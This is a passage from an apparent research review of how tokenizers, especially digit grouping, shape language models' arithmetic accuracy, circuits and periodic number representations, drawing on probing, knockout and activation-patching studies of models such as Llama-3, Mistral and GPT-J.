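GPT-3.5's errors depended strongly on whether the tokens lined up. When digits are grouped from the left in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the operands become 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6, but the answer has an extra digit and becomes 118 · 315 · 36. Every token of the answer covers different decimal places from the operands' tokens. With this grouping, GPT-3.5 solved only 8% of problems whose answer was longer than both operands. In nearly all its failures, it got the first token right and the next digit wrong. When the answer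 was as long as one of the operands, the model did about equally well whether digits were grouped from the left or the right.

With either grouping, most of the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token. A carry from the next token would change that digit, so these errors fit the idea that a model has trouble accounting for digits beyond the token it is writing. Baeumel and colleagues later found similar errors in Llama-3.

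Some developers have since changed their tokenizers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups digits from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1 · 234 · 567, and cites Singh and Strouse's work as the reason. With this grouping, the formula for sums modulo 1,000 holds for numbers of any length.

With an open model, researchers can supply the tokens directly, so they don't need separators. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. With its normal tokenization, which splits 8492079913 into 849 · 207 · 991 · 3, the model solved 36.5% of the problems. When they grouped the digits from the right, as 8 · 492 · 079 · 913, it solved 70.2%, even though it hadn't been trained on this grouping.

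If Llama still produced its usual tokens here, its answer tokens did not line up with the operand tokens. The gain would then have to come from something other than alignment, such as the fixed place value that each input token gets when digits are grouped from the right.

This experiment did not use single digits. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which Zheng and colleagues split the entire text into characters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy fell from 82% to 66% for Llama and from 87% to 79% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison favors Qwen because it always reads numbers one digit at a time, so only the tokenization of its words changed. For Llama, the tokenization of both words and numbers changed, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the numbers.

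These scores don't show whether the model combines the digits into something like its usual representation of 226 and then uses its usual circuit, or relies on different neurons that reach the same answer.

### The same test on a circuit

An experiment on the heuristic neurons could distinguish these possibilities, though nobody seems to have run it. Llama-3 has a token for each digit, so a researcher could feed it 226 − 68 as 2 · 2 · 6 · − · 6 · 8. The researcher would first need to find problems that the model solves with both kinds of input and check that it still writes the answer, 158, as one token.

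The researcher would then repeat the knockout experiment of Nikankin and colleagues with numbers split into digits. For each problem, they would remove the heuristic neurons that apply to it and, as a separate control, the same number of heuristic neurons that do not. If removing the applicable neurons hurts performance as much as it does with normal input, those neurons respond to a number's value rather than to a particular token.

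Activation patching could test the same thing without removing anything. The researcher would copy the neurons' activations from a normal run on another problem, such as 21 + 17, into the run with split digits. The answer should then move from 158 towards 38. The two runs need different problems because activations from the same problem might carry over an answer the model had already computed in the normal run.

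The early part of the circuit would probably have to change, because attention would first have to combine the digits of each operand. If so, blocking earlier attention into the operand positions should make the model fail, although it did no harm with normal input.

The heuristics study used Llama-3-8B, a base model (one without instruction tuning), which could be a problem for this experiment. Zheng and colleagues found that base models of the Llama-3.1 and OLMo 2 families produce barely legible text when their input is split into characters. They attribute this to the model treating the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitating them. After 2 · 2 · 6, a base model might therefore write 158 as the separate tokens 1, 5 and 8, which would make the single-token measurements useless. An instruction-tuned version would be safer, but the researcher would first need to confirm that it contains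 the same heuristic neurons.

Even a clear positive result would show only that the heuristics, once learned, can work with digits as input. It could not show that a model trained on single digits would learn those heuristics, and the answer would still be one token. Splitting the output is harder because, as with the year prompt that ends in 17, Llama-3's tokenizer never places a digit directly after the token 1 in ordinary text. If the prompt supplied the 1 and the model failed to continue with 5, the unfamiliar position alone might be the reason.

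### Sets of models that differ only in their tokenizer

Comparing circuits learned from ordinary text requires language models trained in the same way but with different tokenizers. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) provides fourteen such models. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors, and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text in five languages. The models started from the same random weights, including the same initial vector for any token that two vocabularies share.

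The tokenizers come from existing models. Those of Gemma 2, Qwen 3, Phi-3 and two others split numbers into single digits, while those of Llama 3.2, GPT-4o and one other split them into groups of up to three digits. The models with the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 tokenizers are probably the most useful pair for a circuit study, because the two tokenizers have vocabularies of similar size and divide text by nearly the same rules, except for numbers. However, the Llama version was trained on about 10% more text than the Qwen version, because all the models were trained on the same number of tokens and Llama's tokens hold more text on average.

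These models probably cannot add well enough. They score between 77% and 93% on TokSuite's mathematics questions, but the questions are elementary and multiple-choice, and choosing between four given answers is much easier than producing a three-digit sum. Altıntaş and colleagues also chose questions that most of the models could answer, so that they could measure how much harder each question became after changes in spelling or format. They left broader mathematics tasks out of the benchmark because models of this size performed too inconsistently on them. Pythia-6.9B, which is larger and trained on about three times as many tokens, solved only 30% of additions in the heuristics study.

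Researchers could get around this in two ways. They could train a pair of the models further on the same additions until both solve them, and then compare the circuits. The extra training would strongly shape those circuits, but the tokenizer would remain the main difference between the models. Or they could start with the greater-than task, in which a model completes the end year of a war. GPT-2 small can do this with a fraction of the parameters, so the TokSuite models can probably do it without further training.

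A second set of models would help with another problem, which is that models can differ even when they share a tokenizer. The models in *TokEval* (2026) have 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order with 85 different tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) used 33 training runs covering 24 of these tokenizers, so some tokenizers have repeated runs that could serve as a baseline.

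TokEval also includes a tokenizer that groups digits from the right. On general measures, such as how much text fits into a token, it scores almost the same as another tokenizer in the set, modelled on GPT-4o's, so the two seem to differ in little besides the direction of grouping. This pair comes closer than anything in TokSuite to changing only how numbers are tokenized, although neither tokenizer splits numbers into single digits.

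These models are probably no better at arithmetic. They trained on only about 10 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the TokSuite models. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that scores on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between runs.

Cross-tokenizer distillation starts from a model that can already calculate. Researchers give a copy of the model a new tokenizer and train the copy to reproduce the original's predictions. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* used this method to control how many digits go into each token. It also tested special encodings for numbers and models that read bytes. None of these three approaches offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than standard byte-pair encoding.

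For circuit work, a distilled model would only have to solve enough three-digit additions and subtractions for researchers to trace how it does so, even if it did no better than the original. The larger problem is that a distilled copy starts with the original's weights and may keep much of its circuit. If a version of Llama-3 with single-digit tokens still used the same heuristic neurons, they might be left over from the original training. Finding a different circuit would be more informative, especially if a second copy, distilled the same way with the old tokenizer, had kept the neurons.

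## Number representations that recur across tokenizers

Llama-3 encodes 347 as one token and Mistral encodes it as three, but the two models seem to represent such numbers similarly. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, recovered the decimal digits of numbers from both models with almost the same accuracy. Other studies have found the same repeating patterns in the number vectors of many models. These findings are the best evidence that some of what models learn about numbers does not depend on the tokenizer. A model has to represent two numbers before it can add them, so a shared representation might lead to a shared circuit, but it does not guarantee one.

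### Decimal digits in Llama-3 and Mistral

Levy and Geva observed that when Llama-3 8B adds seven numbers and gets the sum wrong, its answer is usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For example, if the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. A model that stored only a number's approximate size would mostly be off by small amounts, so Levy and Geva suspected that Llama-3 represents each digit separately.

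They gave the models numbers up to 2,000, recorded the activations at each number's last token, and trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe converts the activations into two coordinates. For a digit *t*, the target is

(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

which places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. On 200 numbers that were not in the training set, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama-3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from layer 3 on. For digits in most other number bases, accuracy was 20% or less.

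A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a tiny error gives the wrong number. The models may still encode the exact value, since the digits together determine it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used a probe that combines many waves of different lengths, and in most cases it recovered the exact value of numbers in ordinary text with over 90% accuracy.

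The result is less surprising for Mistral than for Llama-3. Mistral's attention heads only have to copy the earlier digits to the position of the last one. Llama-3 starts with a single vector for 347 that has no built-in connection to 3, 4 or 7, so the model must have learned the digits from text. About half of the test numbers are also longer than one Llama-3 token. Llama-3 splits 1732 into 173 and 2, for example, so it has to bring the first three digits to the position of the 2.

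A linear probe could reach high accuracy even if a model did not arrange the digits in a circle, because it could map ten unrelated directions onto ten points of a circle. Better evidence for the circle comes from an intervention, which Levy and Geva ran only in Llama-3 8B. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the activation at the number along the two directions of one digit's probe. If the digits lie on a circle, this moves the digit to the opposite side, which adds 5 and drops any carry. Reversing the tens digit should therefore turn 375 into 325.

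The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. If near misses count, the figures rise to between 47% and 50%. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the circle does affect the answer. But the model usually missed the exact number, even though Levy and Geva made the reversed component 19 times as large. They suggest that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or that some information leaves the position before layer 3. Both models' activations contain the decimal digits, but only in Llama-3 is there evidence that later layers use them in circular form.

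### Periodic patterns learned from text

Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch and also studied what models learn about numbers from ordinary text. They ordered each model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 and used Fourier analysis to measure how strongly the vectors repeat at each interval. A spike at period 10 means that the vectors for numbers ten apart have something in common. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn one fixed vector per word.

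The same spikes appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than nearby ones. The spikes therefore can't be evidence that a model has learned anything useful for arithmetic, so Fu and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder from its vector.

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for this but not sufficient. Sorting the numbers by their last digit gives ten groups, each with an average vector. The strength of the patterns that repeat every ten numbers measures how far apart these averages are. If it is zero, the averages coincide and the probe cannot use them to tell the groups apart. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe could then beat chance. This is slightly too strong, because equal averages rule out perfect separation but not better-than-chance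 accuracy. For example, two groups of points at −1, −1, 2 and at 1, 1, −2 both average zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six points correctly.

Different averages are not enough, because the numbers within each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap. The proof uses an example in which each number is a point on a line:

position = last digit + *B* × number of tens

If *B* is 0.001, 347 is at 7.034, and all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, so a probe can read the last digit perfectly. If *B* is 100, 347 is at 3,407, 348 is at 3,408 and 351 is at 3,501, so numbers with different last digits alternate along the whole line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so it would get at most 10.9% of the numbers right. But the averages for the ten last digits are exactly as far apart as before, so the pattern at period 10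 is just as strong.

This also happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10, but a probe could not read the last digit from its vectors. They report the results as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. All the systems in this table have the spikes:

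| System | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Transformer that can see only one number at a time | 45 |
| Transformer trained on text with numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Transformer trained on text with random numbers at their usual frequencies | Chance |
| word2vec, another method with one vector per word | 29 |
| LSTM | Chance |

A kappa of 85 corresponds to about 87% of last digits right. Part of the transformer's lead comes from its optimizer, since its kappa was only 72 with the LSTM's optimizer. Architecture matters more, and the LSTM's kappa rose to 39 when Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer. The middle rows show that a transformer learns last digits from the words and other numbers near a number, not just from how common the number is.

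### Which tokenizers these results cover

Fu and colleagues used Llama-3's tokenizer for all the models they trained on text, and they also probed eight released models. The Llama-3 models and DeepSeek-V3 have a token for every number from 0 to 999, Falcon-Mamba has 999 of them, Mamba has 877, and the two GPT-2 models have 819. Remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable in all eight, but remainders on division by 7 were readable only in DeepSeek-V3. None of the eight tokenizes numbers digit by digit. The analysis would not work on a model that does, because it would have vectors for only ten numbers.

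For numbers of up to six digits, Fu and colleagues probed a middle layer at the number's last token and could still read the last digit almost perfectly. This hardly tests whether a model combines a number's tokens, because the last digit is always in the last token. In Llama-3, the last token of a six-digit number even contains all three digits that determine the number's remainder when divided by 1,000. Levy and Geva's probes are a better test because the first digits also had to be read from the model.

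Single digits can have a similar periodic structure. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a model trained on multiplication that represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 can reconstruct this arrangement, the same periods that Fu and colleagues found in the vectors of whole numbers. A second model, trained on the same task by a different method, showed no obvious pattern, so working with digits does not guarantee this structure.

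Štefánik and colleagues make the broadest claim, that different models' number representations are almost perfectly universal. They compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so the perfect agreement is partly a result of that choice. In a second comparison, which does not depend on the choice of 63, the models agreed more on which numbers have similar vectors than on which other tokens have similar vectors.

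All three families use multi-digit tokens, so the claim does not cover single-digit models such as Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen. One experiment is still relevant to them. In a small Llama model, the probes could recover the second-to-last token of a long number from the position of its last token with 99% accuracy, but could hardly recover the token five places back. Llama therefore also collects the parts of a number at its last position, as a single-digit model has to do for any number above 9.

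### Helices and the addition of angles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* connects the periodic patterns to a calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B additions of two numbers below 100. They describe the representation of a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself and, for each period *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

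Each pair is a position on a circle. Combining a circle with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is one step higher and a little further round than the last.

To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers changed the first number, *a*, in an addition, then replaced its activation with the one the fitted helix gives for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 3.1 for a fit based on powers of *a*. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

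Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, which is the Clock method from the work on small networks. On the circle with period 10, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, or one full turn and 72 degrees, the position of 2. Circles may be useful because they tolerate noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding positions on the line. The line fit very closely, but this method gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80%.

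GPT-J's errors look like those Levy and Geva found in Llama-3. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 74% were exactly 10 too high or too low. Failed carries do not seem to be the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits produced a carry.

The account has two important gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two angles. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B than for the other two models, and they think Llama likely uses a modified method.

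Every operand and answer was a single token in all three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models with other tokenizers must add numbers differently, and that Gemma 2 9B needs extra steps to combine the digits. Nobody has tested the helix account on a model with single-digit tokens, a limitation it shares with the bag of heuristics.

### One sum, two orders of calculation

Suppose that Llama-3 and Mistral both represent each digit of 147 and 255 on a circle, and that both add the units by adding angles. They would still produce the answer, 402, in a different order:

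| Last token before the pass | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| = | Writes 402 | Writes 4 |
| 4 | Already finished | Writes 0 |
| 0 | Already finished | Writes 2 |

At the equals sign, Llama-3 needs the units digit of the sum, but Mistral needs only the carry from the lower digits. The units circle does not contain the carry, since 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 end at the same point on it but only 7 + 5 produces a carry. Mistral therefore needs another source, such as the approximate size of the two units digits.

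How a model handles the carry in 47 + 55 also depends on the kind of circle it uses. If the tens digits have their own circle, 4 and 5 make 9, and the model has to add the carry to get 0. On Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 100, the last two digits are represented together. The number 47 is at 169.2 degrees and 55 is at 198. Their sum is 7.2 degrees more than a full turn, which is the position of 2, so the answer ends in 02 and the carry needs no separate step. A probe for the tens digit could do fairly well with either circle, because the numbers from 40 to 49 also lie next to each other on the circle with period 100, so its accuracy would not distinguish between these two ways of adding.

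This derivation shows only that models with the same representation can calculate differently. The lookahead study by Baeumel and colleagues, which builds on Levy and Geva's finding, suggests that Llama-3 and Mistral do. At the equals sign, its probes could recover the last digit of the sum only in Llama-3. The two models therefore represent input numbers similarly but differ in how much of the answer is available when they start generating it.

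In the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, Zhong and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues agreed that both networks place their inputs on circles, but disagreed about how the networks combine them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that if each neuron adds one wave for each input and treats the inputs alike, the stage where the network combines the inputs can represent a disc or a torus but not the Clock's circle of sums. They think their reanalysis makes universality possible again.

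The input representation could not settle that dispute. The representation of intermediate results was more informative, and it differs between Llama-3 and Mistral.

### Universality of representations

A defender of universality could reply that representations were always what models were most likely to share. Models with different tokenizers learn from much the same text, in which people write numbers in decimal, but the order in which a model calculates an answer's digits has to fit the tokens it writes. This would explain why Llama-3 and Mistral both represent numbers by their decimal digits but calculate those digits in different orders. Olah and colleagues' early evidence for universality was also mostly about features, such as curve detectors, rather than complete circuits.

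This position is reasonable and could be useful in practice, because a method that depends only on how a model represents numbers should be easier to apply to a new model than a list of neurons. Štefánik and colleagues took multiplications and divisions that a model got wrong and moved its activations towards the pattern their probe associates with the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, which shows that later layers use the representation. The experiment does not offer a general way to fix errors, because they had to know the right answer in advance and they report results for the best intervention strength at each layer.

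But the reply is narrower than the original hypothesis, which covered circuits as well as features. Barez and colleagues also expect the opposite pattern, a weak form of universality in which models share algorithms but may represent things differently. Llama-3 and Mistral share a representation of their inputs and seem to differ in part of the algorithm.

The evidence for the reply also comes mostly from models with multi-digit tokens. For language models that read single digits, the main evidence is Levy and Geva's probes in Mistral and the direction for a number's size that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen. The Qwen result includes a causal test, but it concerns a number's size, not its decimal digits.
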